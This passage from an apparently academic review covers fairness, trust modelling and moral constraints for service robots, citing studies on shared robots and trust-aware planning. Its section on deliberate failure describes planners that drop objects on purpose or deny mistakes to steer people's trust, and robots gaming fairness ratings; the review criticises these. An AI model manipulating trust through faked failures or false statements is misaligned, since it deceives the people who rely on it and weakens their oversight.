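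The researchers then tried a formula based on equity. A person's outcome is the number of tasks of each kind they complete, weighted by how much they like that kind, and their input is their total ability. If one teammate has a total ability of 1.2 and the other 0.8, outcomes of 6 and 4 are fair, because the ratio of outcome to input is 5 for both. This is a debatable reading of Adams, who also counted effort as an input. Under the formula, a less able worker who tries hard deserves a lower outcome than a more able one who makes little effort.

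The new robot gave output a weight of 70% and equity 30%. Seven new participants rated its fairness at 5.00 on average, up from 3.33. But the rating of the robot that considered only output rose even more, from 2.67 to 4.86, although its formula had not changed. Between the two studies, the researchers had switched to a different kind of team and had begun telling participants what each robot took into account. This explanation may have raised the ratings more than the new formula did, but the groups were too small to be sure.

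### Procedure, respect and explanation

Research on organisational justice, which studies how fairly people feel their workplace treats them, gives one reason an explanation might help. It distinguishes four kinds of justice, illustrated here with a nurse whose ward shares the hospital delivery robot with other wards.

| Kind of justice | What it concerns | The nurse's question |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | The outcome | Does my ward get its share of deliveries? |
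| Procedural | How someone reaches the decision | Does the same rule apply to every ward, and can I challenge it? |
| Interpersonal | Respect | Does the robot drive off while I am talking to it? |
| Informational | Explanation | Does the robot tell me why I have to wait? |

Some researchers combine the last two as interactional justice. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) does so in a study of Kiva, a nonprofit whose software recommends small loans to lenders. The researchers held workshops with nine employees and used the results to develop measures for all three kinds of justice. Employees who worked with borrowers tended to care about different things from those who worked with lenders, but no borrowers or lenders took part. A hospital could use the same method to choose measures for its robot, such as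 how long each ward waits and how many complaints lead to a change.

The bandit algorithm deals only with the first row of the table. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) covers more of the table by proposing a design for robots that use large language models to decide whom to help. Station staff choose one rule, such as urgent needs first or order of arrival, from a short approved list. If a tourist asks for directions just as a distressed person reports a lost wallet, the robot tells the tourist that urgent needs come first and that it will be back. The tourist can object to the wait and can ask for a member of staff, but cannot change the rule. The robot records the episode for later review.

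Ng has not tested the design and warns that some people may find it harder than others to object. An objection may also come too late to help the person who makes it, since a tourist with a train to catch will not wait for a review. Delay is less of a problem in the hospital, because nurses use the same robot every day and would still benefit from a better rule the following week.

### How judgements change during a game

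Fairness Theory, developed by the organisational psychologists Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano, divides a judgement of unfairness into three components: someone is worse off (reduced welfare), whoever is responsible could have acted differently (conduct), and the action broke an ethical standard (moral transgression). A nurse who waits an hour for a robot to bring medicine is worse off, but is unlikely to call the robot unfair if it was stuck in a broken lift or was carrying blood to an emergency.

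Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, used the theory in an experiment with 40 people. Each played the video game Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, while a small humanoid robot, Nao, shot enemies for one side or the other. In the first of three two-minute rounds, Nao helped both players equally. In each of the other two, it helped only one player for one minute and both equally for the other minute. It favoured Shutter for half of the participants and the participant for the rest. After each round, participants watched a video of it and rated the fairness of Nao's support at three points, from 1 to 5.

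When Nao favoured one player in the first minute, the average rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92 and recovered only to 2.22, a rise that was not statistically significant. When it did so in the second minute, the rating fell from 3.28 to 1.82. The recovery after early favouritism may have been small because the researchers had asked participants to judge the whole game up to that point, and a minute of one-sided help followed by a minute of equal help still gives one player about three quarters of the total. This explanation is simpler than supposing that people held a grudge.

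Participants who benefited from the favouritism did not rate it as significantly fairer than those who lost out, so self-interest explains little of the result. Even equal help received an average fairness rating of only 3.35. Participants trusted Nao's competence and morals less after the unequal rounds. But they marked 41% of the moral trust questions as not applicable, which suggests many did not see Nao as something that could be moral or immoral.

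The researchers also tested whether the three components could predict when a participant would find Nao unfair, using the answers of the 20 people who had received less help than Shutter. The simplest rules predicted unfairness whenever the participant reported one particular component, and another rule required all three. In the table, recall is the proportion of unfair moments that a rule identified, precision is the proportion of its predictions of unfairness that were correct, and F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score.

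| Component reported | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced welfare | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Moral transgression | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Conduct | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Requiring all three components made the predictions worse overall, because a single missing component was enough to rule out unfairness. Conduct was the weakest predictor. Most participants thought Nao could have acted differently at almost any time, so their answers differed little between fair and unfair moments.

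These scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that always predicted unfairness would score 0.75 if participants found 60% of the moments unfair. The researchers did not include such a rule in their comparison. In the round with equal help, no rule scored above 0.62. A robot would also have to ask people about each component, and asking whether its behaviour was socially appropriate is very close to asking whether it was fair. Reduced welfare is more practical to measure, since a robot can estimate from the game score how much worse off its choices have left a player.

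A March 2026 follow-up by Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, reanalyses data from the same 40 participants and adds an experiment with 36 pairs of people. This time both players were human, and each could win two dollars by reaching a target score. Shutter either helped both equally, helped whoever was behind, or favoured one player for 50 seconds of every minute. The average rating was 3.71 across the first two conditions and 2.87 for favouritism.

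Ratings of favouritism fell from 3.17 to 2.38 at the end of the game, when players also learned whether they had won the money. The final ratings also depended on what players had expected. Those who had expected even-handed help rated favouritism at 2.11 and even-handed help at 3.85. Those who had expected favouritism rated them at 2.66 and 3.43, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The averages for favouritism combine the players who gained from it with those who lost, so they do not show how strongly each group felt.

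*Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception* (Ahmad and Fukuchi, 2026) formally models how a person's perception of a robot's fairness changes over time. In the model, the person keeps estimating how much more the robot values one teammate than another, and perceived fairness depends on both the estimated bias and the person's confidence in it. Ten deliveries in a row to the same colleague would be much stronger evidence of favouritism than one. The model reproduced the main trends of an earlier study, although the comparison was only qualitative.

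### Sharing out a whole plan

The bandit algorithm chooses one person at a time, whereas a multi-agent planning program receives a whole set of goals and decides who should achieve each one and how. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Planning* (Pozanco and Borrajo, 2022) gives the example of three robots with eight jobs to do in a warehouse. The plan that uses the least energy gives all eight jobs to one robot. The fastest plan uses two robots and leaves the third idle. Pozanco and Borrajo expect fairness to matter even more when the workers are people, who may burn out or ask why a colleague has less to do.

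A planner can measure fairness by the number of goals each worker achieves or by the cost of each worker's actions. For either quantity, it can apply the maximin principle or minimise the gap between the largest and smallest amounts. The choice can change the plan. When eight jobs are divided among three workers, a 4–2–2 split makes the smallest share as large as possible, but only a 3–3–2 split also minimises the gap.

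A planner can satisfy the measures based on workload by creating useless work, such as sending an idle robot round in circles. In tests on 180 standard problems, the program that scored best on the smallest workload did so by making workers carry out unnecessary actions. Pozanco and Borrajo therefore give fairness priority but also include cost, so their planners choose the lower-cost of two equally fair plans.

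They also compare two ways of building a plan. The simpler one assigns the jobs first and plans afterwards, but a fair assignment may turn out to be impossible to carry out. For example, three of the warehouse jobs require a hammer, but there are only two hammers and a robot cannot put one down for another to use, so no plan can give each robot one of these jobs, even though that assignment looks fair. Assigning and planning together avoids this mistake but requires more computation. It solved at most 142 of the problems within the time limit, compared with at least 170 when the program assigned the jobs first.

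Fairness led to only a modest loss of efficiency in these tests. Planners that assigned the jobs first scored about 1.2 times worse on efficiency than a planner that ignored fairness, and about 2.2 times better on fairness. But counting jobs or steps does not show who always gets the dull or heavy work, so a planner for people would also need something like Chang and colleagues' data on preferences.

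### Distribution or perception

All these methods optimise how a robot distributes something. A designer could instead make the robot maximise how fair people say it is. Each approach has its own dangers, but a designer might prefer the second because people may stop trusting a robot even when its allocation seems fair in theory.

A robot can give two people equal time and still be far more useful to one of them. *Exploring fairness in service robotics* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) points out, for instance, that speech recognition may work better for some accents than for others. The paper proposes assessing service robots at several levels, because unfairness can come from the data, the algorithm, the robot's body or the safety standards that apply to it. An exoskeleton designed without regard to anatomical differences, for example, may assist men better than women.

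The proposal has four dimensions: clear law, prevention of discrimination, protection of users from exploitation, and transparency with accountability. It is based on an analysis of legal and scientific literature and provides no score for a planner to use. It is still a useful check on the bandit algorithm, which could guarantee each worker a third of the deliveries even if the robot's handle was too high for one of them.

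Maximising perceived fairness has worse problems, because a robot can raise its ratings without treating anyone better. Chang, Pope and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, studied 30 people working with a robot and found that the robot seemed fairer when it made an effort and worked fluently. A robot that learned from ratings might therefore learn to look as if it is making an effort. It might also learn to announce favouritism in advance, since the players who expected favouritism from Shutter did not rate the favouritism significantly lower than even-handed help.

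A robot that maximises total fairness ratings also favours people who complain. Suppose two nurses each get half of a robot's time, and one rates its fairness at 2 and the other at 4. Giving the first nurse 70% of the time raises her rating to 5. If the second nurse doesn't notice or is too polite to object, her rating stays at 4. The total rises from 6 to 9, so the robot would choose the unequal split.

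The robot should therefore plan with a distribution, such as a minimum share agreed with the people who work with it, and its operators should treat ratings as evidence about whether that distribution is right. If the nurses' ratings fall while their shares stay the same, the operators should ask them why. The nurses may want a different minimum, or they may only want the robot to tell them why they are waiting.

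## Modelling people's trust in a robot

A delivery robot saves a hospital little work if nurses carry the medicine themselves because they expect the robot to fail. If they trust it too much, nobody checks whether the medicine arrived. Researchers have therefore built models that estimate how much a person trusts a robot from moment to moment, and planning algorithms that use this estimate to decide what the robot does next.

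### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of this research uses the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals, although the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) includes the robot's capacities, reliability, safety and social behaviour in its trustworthiness. Reliance is something a person does, such as giving the robot a delivery to make.

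An experiment on hospital deliveries illustrates the difference. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) gave participants 50 points if they sent a robot out alone and it succeeded, and took away 100 if it failed. Participants got 30 points if they steered the robot by remote control instead. Robots sent out alone succeeded 75% of the time.

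Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, treat reliance as a comparison of expected values. If a participant thinks the robot will succeed with probability p, sending it out is worth 50p − 100(1 − p) points, which exceeds the 30 points for steering it only if p is above about 0.87. Someone who correctly believes that the robot succeeds 75% of the time should therefore steer it, so low reliance does not necessarily mean too little trust. Someone who believes that it succeeds 90% of the time will send it out expecting 35 points, but will get 12.5 on average.

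Zahedi and colleagues also define trust calibration exactly. They call trust appropriate when the probability a person assigns to the robot fulfilling a particular "contract" equals the actual probability. A contract might be to deliver the right medicine to the right ward within ten minutes. A nurse can be well calibrated about that contract and still overestimate how well the robot handles glass bottles.

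### Inferring trust from interventions

The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, estimates every few seconds how much a supervisor trusts a robot. The supervisor watches the robot follow a boundary, such as a coastline, and can take over the controls. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists the model's four inputs: whether the robot is doing its task properly, whether the supervisor intervenes, whether they report a rise or fall in trust, and how they rate their trust from 0 to 1.

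The model first predicts trust from the robot's performance and then corrects the prediction using the person's behaviour. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) gives the fitted numbers for one user. Let p be 1 when the robot performs well and 0 when it fails. The expected change in this user's trust over three seconds is

−0.0089 + 0.0153 pₖ + 0.0029 (pₖ − pₖ₋₁)

Trust rises by 0.0064 when the robot keeps working well. It falls by 0.0118 when the robot first fails, and by another 0.0089 for every further three seconds of failure. After 15 seconds of failure, the robot would need about 21 seconds of good work to restore the earlier level.

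Interventions then help to estimate the current level of trust. For the same user, if trust is steady and there is no outside reason to intervene, the modelled probability of an intervention is over 99% when trust is 0.80, but only about 9% when it is 0.85. An intervention is therefore strong evidence that trust is below roughly 0.84. The model outputs a probability for each of 300 levels of trust.

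Xu fitted a separate model to five sessions from each of 21 people and tested it on that person's next five. The typical error in predicting their ratings was 0.12 when the model updated once a session and 0.16 when it updated every three seconds. The predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants, but five test sessions per person are enough to detect only a very strong correlation.

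Xu also built robots that react when the estimate of trust drops. The robots limit changes in speed and steering, which smooths out jerky movements and makes them look hesitant, so that the supervisor may step in and help.

### Counting successes and failures

A simpler model assumes that a person keeps a tally of the robot's successes and failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) represents trust by a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The predicted trust is the mean, α ÷ (α + β).

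Suppose a nurse starts at (2, 2), which is a trust of 0.5, and each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 2. After three successful deliveries and one failure, the numbers are (5, 4), so her trust is 5/9, or about 0.56. The order of events doesn't affect this result, which is questionable because Desai and colleagues found in earlier experiments that early failures led to much lower trust than late ones.

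If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, predicted trust eventually settles at

r wₛ ÷ (r wₛ + (1 − r) w_f)

This equals r only if successes and failures have the same weight. With a weight of 1 for successes and 2 for failures, trust in a robot that succeeds 75% of the time settles at 0.6, however long the nurse works with it. Guo and Yang found that most people gave failures more weight than successes. Either these people never become calibrated, or their ratings also reflect something besides the success rate they expect, such as how much a failure would matter to them.

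The data came from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials each. The drones looked for threats in images and were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants also steered the drones and could see only one of the two tasks at a time. They rated their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang fitted the model to each new person from the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, using the values fitted to the other 38 people as a starting assumption.

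The model's typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage because Guo and Yang left out the information about interventions that it normally uses. Their own model depends on regular ratings. Its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25 trials, and a busy nurse might give ratings even less often.

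Some people's trust did not fit the tally at all. Guo and Yang call one group oscillators, because their trust swung up and down, and another disbelievers, because their trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) extends the beta model by updating it throughout a task, using a continuous measure of performance.

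### Apologies, explanations and denials

A hidden Markov model treats trust as one of a few states that cannot be observed directly, rather than as a value on a scale. Mangalindan and colleagues used two states, low and high trust, in the delivery experiment. Their model estimates the probability that trust is high from the participant's choice to send or steer the robot, the outcome, and the robot's message after a failure.

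The model updates its estimate of a participant's trust after the participant's choice and again after the robot's delivery. It estimates that 6% of participants begin with high trust. Participants with high trust always send the robot out alone on a delivery to one room, while those with low trust do so 51% of the time. If a participant sends it alone, the probability that they have high trust rises from 6% to about 11%. If the delivery succeeds, someone with low trust moves to high trust with a probability of 0.21, which raises the overall probability of high trust to about 30%.

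The researchers fitted these probabilities to pooled data from 16 people, after excluding three who did not seem to take the task seriously. Each participant completed 60 trials. After a failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a longer one that described a repair, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
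| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Participant steers the robot | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Denial was best at keeping trust high, and the long explanation was best at restoring it. These differences are uncertain because there would have been only about 60 failures for each kind of message even if participants had sent the robot out every time. The robots also never stayed silent after a failure, so the results don't show whether an apology works better than saying nothing. The estimated probability of high trust did rise with participants' own ratings from 1 to 10.

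A bigger problem is that a message that kept participants' trust high made them more likely to choose the worse option, because they scored more by steering than by sending a robot that failed a quarter of the time. The long explanations and the promises also assured people that the mistake would not happen again, but the success rate stayed at 75%.

### Different people and changing robots

People may differ too much for a trust model to use the same numbers for everyone. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. A supervisor could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. Participants reported each rise or fall in their trust, and each report counted as a change of five percentage points.

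In the model, the next level of trust is a weighted sum of the current level, the robots' recent performance and a constant. Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-term average. The model has one set of weights for good performance and another for bad, so trust can fall faster than it rises. The researchers fitted the weights to individuals, to everyone together, and to three groups, which they called ambivalent (59% of participants), pessimistic (33%) and optimistic (8%).

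The group models had smaller worst-case errors than the model for everyone. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups even had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models, probably because a person's first session did not predict their second well. A hospital could therefore assign a new nurse to a group instead of questioning her at length. But for the pessimistic group, the fitted weight on performance was negative, so the model predicts less trust when the robots do better. It is more likely that these people were reacting to something the performance measure left out than that better performance lowered their trust.

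What colleagues say about a robot may affect how much a person trusts it. *TIP* (2023) models trust in teams of several people and robots, and draws on reputation systems in which a buyer can learn about a seller from other buyers. A nurse who hears that the robot lost a parcel on another ward may trust it less before it has made any mistake on hers.

The robot's reliability can also change, and the beta model adapts slowly because old evidence never loses its weight. After 90 successes and 10 failures, the nurse in the earlier example has a predicted trust of 0.81. If a faulty update then makes the robot fail half the time, ten more deliveries lower it only to 0.75.

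Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, study the reverse case, in which a robot learns how far to trust a person or another machine whose advice may change in reliability. The robot assigns a probability to each of five levels of adviser quality, from random to nearly perfect. An adviser of quality λ recommends an action of value Q with a probability proportional to exp(λQ). If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, an adviser with λ = 1 recommends the best one 67% of the time, and one with λ = 0 picks at random. After each suggestion, the robot jointly updates its probabilities for the adviser's quality and the state of the world.

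In Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulated chase, a robot without advice scored −10.7 on average. With a poor adviser, a robot that simply followed the advice scored −13.7, and one that learned the adviser's quality scored −8.0. In another version, the robot assumed a 5% chance at each step that the adviser's quality had changed, and it recovered faster when good advice turned bad. But when the robot could choose whether to ask and the adviser was random throughout, this assumption made it ask far more often, almost six times a round compared with once in three rounds for a robot that assumed constant quality. The same idea could make a model of a nurse's trust respond faster after an update, but no people took part in the simulation, so someone would have to test whether nurses reason this way.

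### Planning to be trusted

These models only estimate trust. A planner can also account for trust when choosing the robot's actions, because those actions affect people's later trust, which affects what they let the robot do.

A robot might have an easy task worth 1 point and a hard one worth 5. It never fails, but a person lets it act with a probability equal to their trust in it. Trust starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.2 after each success. By the second task, trust is 0.7 if the person allowed the first and 0.5 if they did not, for an average of 0.6.

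| Order | First task | Second task | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, then hard | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Hard, then easy | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 3.1 |

A planner that models how trust changes starts with the easy task. If it assumed that trust would stay at 0.5, both orders would have an expected score of 3 points, and it would have no basis for choosing between them.

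Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner as a POMDP, with the person's trust as the hidden part of the state. In the paper's task, a person and a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or picks up the object instead, in which case the team scores 0. If the robot succeeds, the team earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot fails, the team scores 0 for dropping a bottle, loses 4 points for dropping the can and loses 9 for breaking the glass.

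The model takes the object and the outcome as inputs. Trust runs from 1 to 7, and its next value is a linear function of the current one plus random noise, with different coefficients for each outcome. The person's trust determines how likely they think the robot is to succeed with an object. If that probability is b, the person lets the robot continue with a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)), where x = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

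If b rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability that the person lets the robot take the glass rises from 5% to 86%. For a bottle it rises only from 62% to 71%. Even when trust is low, the person will therefore probably let the robot take a bottle, which gives it a chance to demonstrate its reliability. The planner outputs an action for each combination of objects left on the table and belief about the person's trust.

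Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to intervene, and answered four questions about trust after each object. The model predicted their choices slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihood of −153.4 versus −156.4, where higher is better). The improvement is weak evidence by itself, because the model with trust had more parameters.

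The researchers then compared their planner with one that ignored trust and started with the glass. The robot always succeeded. In an online test with 201 people, teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher, and participants intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In a laboratory test with a real robot and 20 people, nobody in the trust-aware group took the can, and participants in that group intervened 71% less often on the glass.

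This is good evidence that the order matters, but it does not show that the robot needs to estimate trust. A fixed rule to start with the safest object might have worked as well, and the study did not test one. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early success with the glass raised some people's trust enough to offset the extra interventions.

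### Failing on purpose

A planner that can raise trust can also lower it. In a variant of the earlier example, the robot is certain to fail the hard task, which loses 5 points, and any failure lowers trust by 0.2. The person has just let it start the easy task. If the robot does this task properly, it earns 1 point, trust rises to 0.7, and the expected total is 1 − 0.7 × 5 = −2.5. If it fails deliberately, it earns nothing, trust falls to 0.3, and the expected total is −1.5, so failing is the better plan.

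Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulations in which the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass. They also reduced the value of a bottle to 0.3 points and allowed the robot to fail deliberately. The robot first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it inferred that trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose, so that the person would be likely to step in when it then reached for the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

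The moral objection is that such a robot manages people's trust instead of deserving it. People judge what a robot can do by its successes and failures, so a robot that fakes a failure misleads them in order to control their behaviour. It also does its job badly in the meantime. In a hospital, the robot could withhold help that a patient needs so that a nurse will be more careful later.

The plan also undermines Chen and colleagues' assumption that people judge the robot by its apparent ability and do not expect it to deceive them. Once a nurse learns that some failures are deliberate, she can no longer tell whether the robot dropped a bottle by accident or on purpose, and the robot's estimate of her trust becomes unreliable.

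Starting with the bottles in the original experiment is much easier to defend, because every success was real and the robot could also handle the glass. If the robot had been bad with glasses, the same order would have been misleading, because the bottles would have raised a person's confidence just before the robot attempted the object it was likely to break.

The deliberate failures arguably protect the person from a worse loss, and the robot had no honest way to do this in the simulation because it had to reach for every object and could not speak. If it could have signalled that it would probably drop the glass, and the person had taken the glass and left it the rest, the team would have scored 2.9 points, far more than with either plan. Adding a warning light would probably be more useful than developing a planner that decides when to drop bottles.

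### Calibration as the aim

Researchers often answer the objection by saying that the robot should aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust. Williams and colleagues, for example, want future systems to guide a supervisor's trust towards "an appropriate equilibrium". Mangalindan and colleagues plan a policy for managing trust and reject denial when the robot is at fault.

Calibrating trust is a better goal than maximising it. In the delivery experiment, a robot that maximised trust would deny its mistakes whenever trust was high, and participants would lose points by relying on it. If the robot aimed for calibration instead, participants could learn that it failed a quarter of the time.

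But the target does not restrict how the robot may reach it. If a nurse thinks a robot succeeds 90% of the time and the true figure is 75%, the robot could calibrate her trust by lying about a past failure. Mazzola and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call justified trust: the robot's real abilities meet people's expectations, and the robot communicates enough for people to understand its behaviour. By that standard, a robot should change trust only by giving people accurate information. Designers could enforce part of this by removing deliberate failures and false statements from the actions the planner can choose.

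The deliberate failures also do not produce calibrated trust, although Chen and colleagues describe them as calibration. They make the person's expectations more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles, which the robot can lift well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using a single number for trust is a limitation. A separate estimate for each kind of task would at least make this error visible.

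A robot that calibrates people's trust also needs an accurate estimate of its own reliability. The simulation supplied the 90% chance of dropping the glass. A hospital robot's estimate might come from tests in another building, and the robot would then persuade nurses of a wrong figure. Showing nurses the robot's record on their own ward and letting them judge would be safer.

### What people have said about trust

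Participants in these studies gave ratings and made choices, but researchers decided what the ratings were about, and none of the studies began by asking participants what trust meant to them. Chen and colleagues' four questions concern how predictable the robot is, whether people can count on it to do its job, whether they have faith that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. The researchers also chose the points for each object.

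The four questions leave out some of what residents of the Swiss nursing home meant by trust, such as confidentiality. The beta model counts a success when a robot brings medicine on time, even if the robot also repeats a private conversation to staff.

Zahedi and colleagues criticise computational models for reducing trust to reliability. Their framework adds the robot's process (how it does a task) and its purpose (whose goals it serves). They tested the framework on 123 people, who rated their trust before and after watching a video of a robot. In one scenario, the robot stacked blocks for either the participant's friend or the friend's rival, and trust afterwards was significantly higher when it helped the friend. In another, the robot completed its task in a needlessly roundabout way, and overall trust still rose. People may therefore forgive a strange method if the result is good, although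 this evidence comes only from a short video about blocks.

This framework can incorporate the most stakeholder input, because the contract comes from the person's own expectations. A resident's contract could include confidentiality, for example. In the experiment, however, the instructions specified what the robot should do and whom the participants wanted it to help.

Stakeholders could contribute to the simpler models too, by deciding what counts as a failure. If one of the three successful deliveries in the beta example involved a breach of confidence and the nurses counted it as a failure, the result would be (4, 6) instead of (5, 4), and predicted trust would fall from 0.56 to 0.40. Nurses could also decide which tasks need separate estimates and which ways of influencing their trust are unacceptable.

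Nurses might object to a robot estimating how much they trust it. A manager could read a record of how often a nurse overrides the robot as a sign that she is uncooperative, even if she carried the medicine herself only because she was already walking to that ward. Before a hospital installs such a model, its staff should be able to decide whether the robot keeps individual estimates, who can see them and when it deletes them.

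## Moral principles as limits on a robot's plans

Designers set a moral limit on a robot's plans when they remove deliberate failures and false statements from its options. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes a general method for setting such limits. Its planner considers only policies that satisfy a moral principle and picks the one that does the task best.

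### Testing whole policies

The method keeps the task separate from the ethics. One part of the model describes the task, in this case as an MDP. Another part, the ethical context, contains the information needed for a moral judgement, such as a list of duties. The moral principle ρ classifies each policy π as moral or immoral. If V(π) is the policy's expected total reward, the planner has to

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π) = true

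Engineers could instead add moral penalties to the reward, as in the hospital example, where one blocked bed counted as much as 28 minutes of late medicine. Svegliato and colleagues object that this puts the task and the ethics on a single scale, and that a small change in the reward can greatly change what the robot does.

Judging whole policies also has an advantage over an ethical governor, a program that checks each action just before the robot takes it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed one for military robots. A governor might let a delivery robot enter an empty corridor because entering harms nobody, but the robot could then block an arriving bed because it has no room to turn. A planner that judges the whole policy accounts for the later blockage before the robot enters.

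The paper gives three versions of the moral principle, each named after an ethical theory. Divine command theory holds that actions are right or wrong because a god commands or forbids them. Prima facie duties, a concept from the philosopher W. D. Ross, are obligations that people should meet unless a stronger one overrides them. Virtue ethics judges an action by whether a virtuous person would do it.

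| Theory | What the designers supply | What a policy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | A set of forbidden states | Avoid every action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each one, and a tolerance τ | Keep the expected total penalty at or below τ |
| Virtue ethics | Records of what moral exemplars did | In each state, take an action that some exemplar took in that state |

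To find the best permitted policy, the planner works with the number of times the robot would take each action in each state, giving less weight to later times. The total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and each of the three principles sets simple limits on them, so linear programming, a standard technique, can solve the problem. When no policy passes the test, Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the system.

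A moral limit can make the robot worse at its task. The price of morality, ψ, measures this loss. It is the largest difference, over all states s, between the value of the best policy overall, π\*, and the value of the best moral policy, π\*ρ:

ψ = maxₛ |V(s; π\*ρ) − V(s; π\*)|

The researchers chose the maximum loss across states because an average could hide a large loss in only a few of them. This figure measures only the loss on the task, not how much good the limit does.

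### A taxi with two routes

Suppose a self-driving taxi can take a fast route of 10 minutes or a slow one of 14. The fast route passes two schools, each with a 50% chance of having a crowd outside. Driving past a crowd at the speed limit adds 4 penalty points, so the expected penalty is 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4. On the slow route, the taxi avoids the schools but holds up traffic on one narrow road, which adds 1 point. If the tolerance is 2, the taxi has to take the slow route, and the price of morality is 4 minutes.

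| Tolerance | Permitted routes | Route taken | Price of morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | None | No plan to compare |
| From 1 to just below 4 | Slow | Slow | 4 minutes |
| 4 or more | Both | Fast | 0 minutes |

This result depends on who sets the penalty and the tolerance. If parents at the schools set the penalty at 4 points per crowd, the taxi stays away. If the taxi company sets it at 2, the fast route's expected penalty falls to 2 and the taxi drives past the schools. The company could get the same result by leaving the penalty unchanged and raising the tolerance to 4. The taxi would satisfy its moral principle in every case, and with either change the company could truthfully report that following the principle added no time to its passengers' trips.

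The table is for a taxi that always takes the same route, but the taxi could also switch between the two routes, as the delivery robot did with its budget of blocked beds. If it picks the fast route at random on one trip in three, its expected penalty is ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2, and the average extra travel time falls to 2 minutes 40 seconds. Parents who agreed to a tolerance of 2 because it seemed to keep the taxi away from the schools would have reason to complain. Designers therefore need to decide whether a tolerance applies to every trip or only to the average.

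### Driving simulations and a test with experts

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three versions in a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. Each road had a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. The car could drive at the limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy.

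| Version | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | No speeding, and below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
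| Exemplars | Cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

As expected, the price rose with more forbidden states and fell with more tolerance. The last row is puzzling because adding the proactive exemplars, who avoid highways and busy places such as the school and the college, raised the price sharply. The formal definition permits any action that at least one exemplar took, so adding exemplars cannot reduce the car's options, and the price should have stayed the same or fallen. The simulation probably used only exemplars who were both cautious and proactive, which differs from the published rule.

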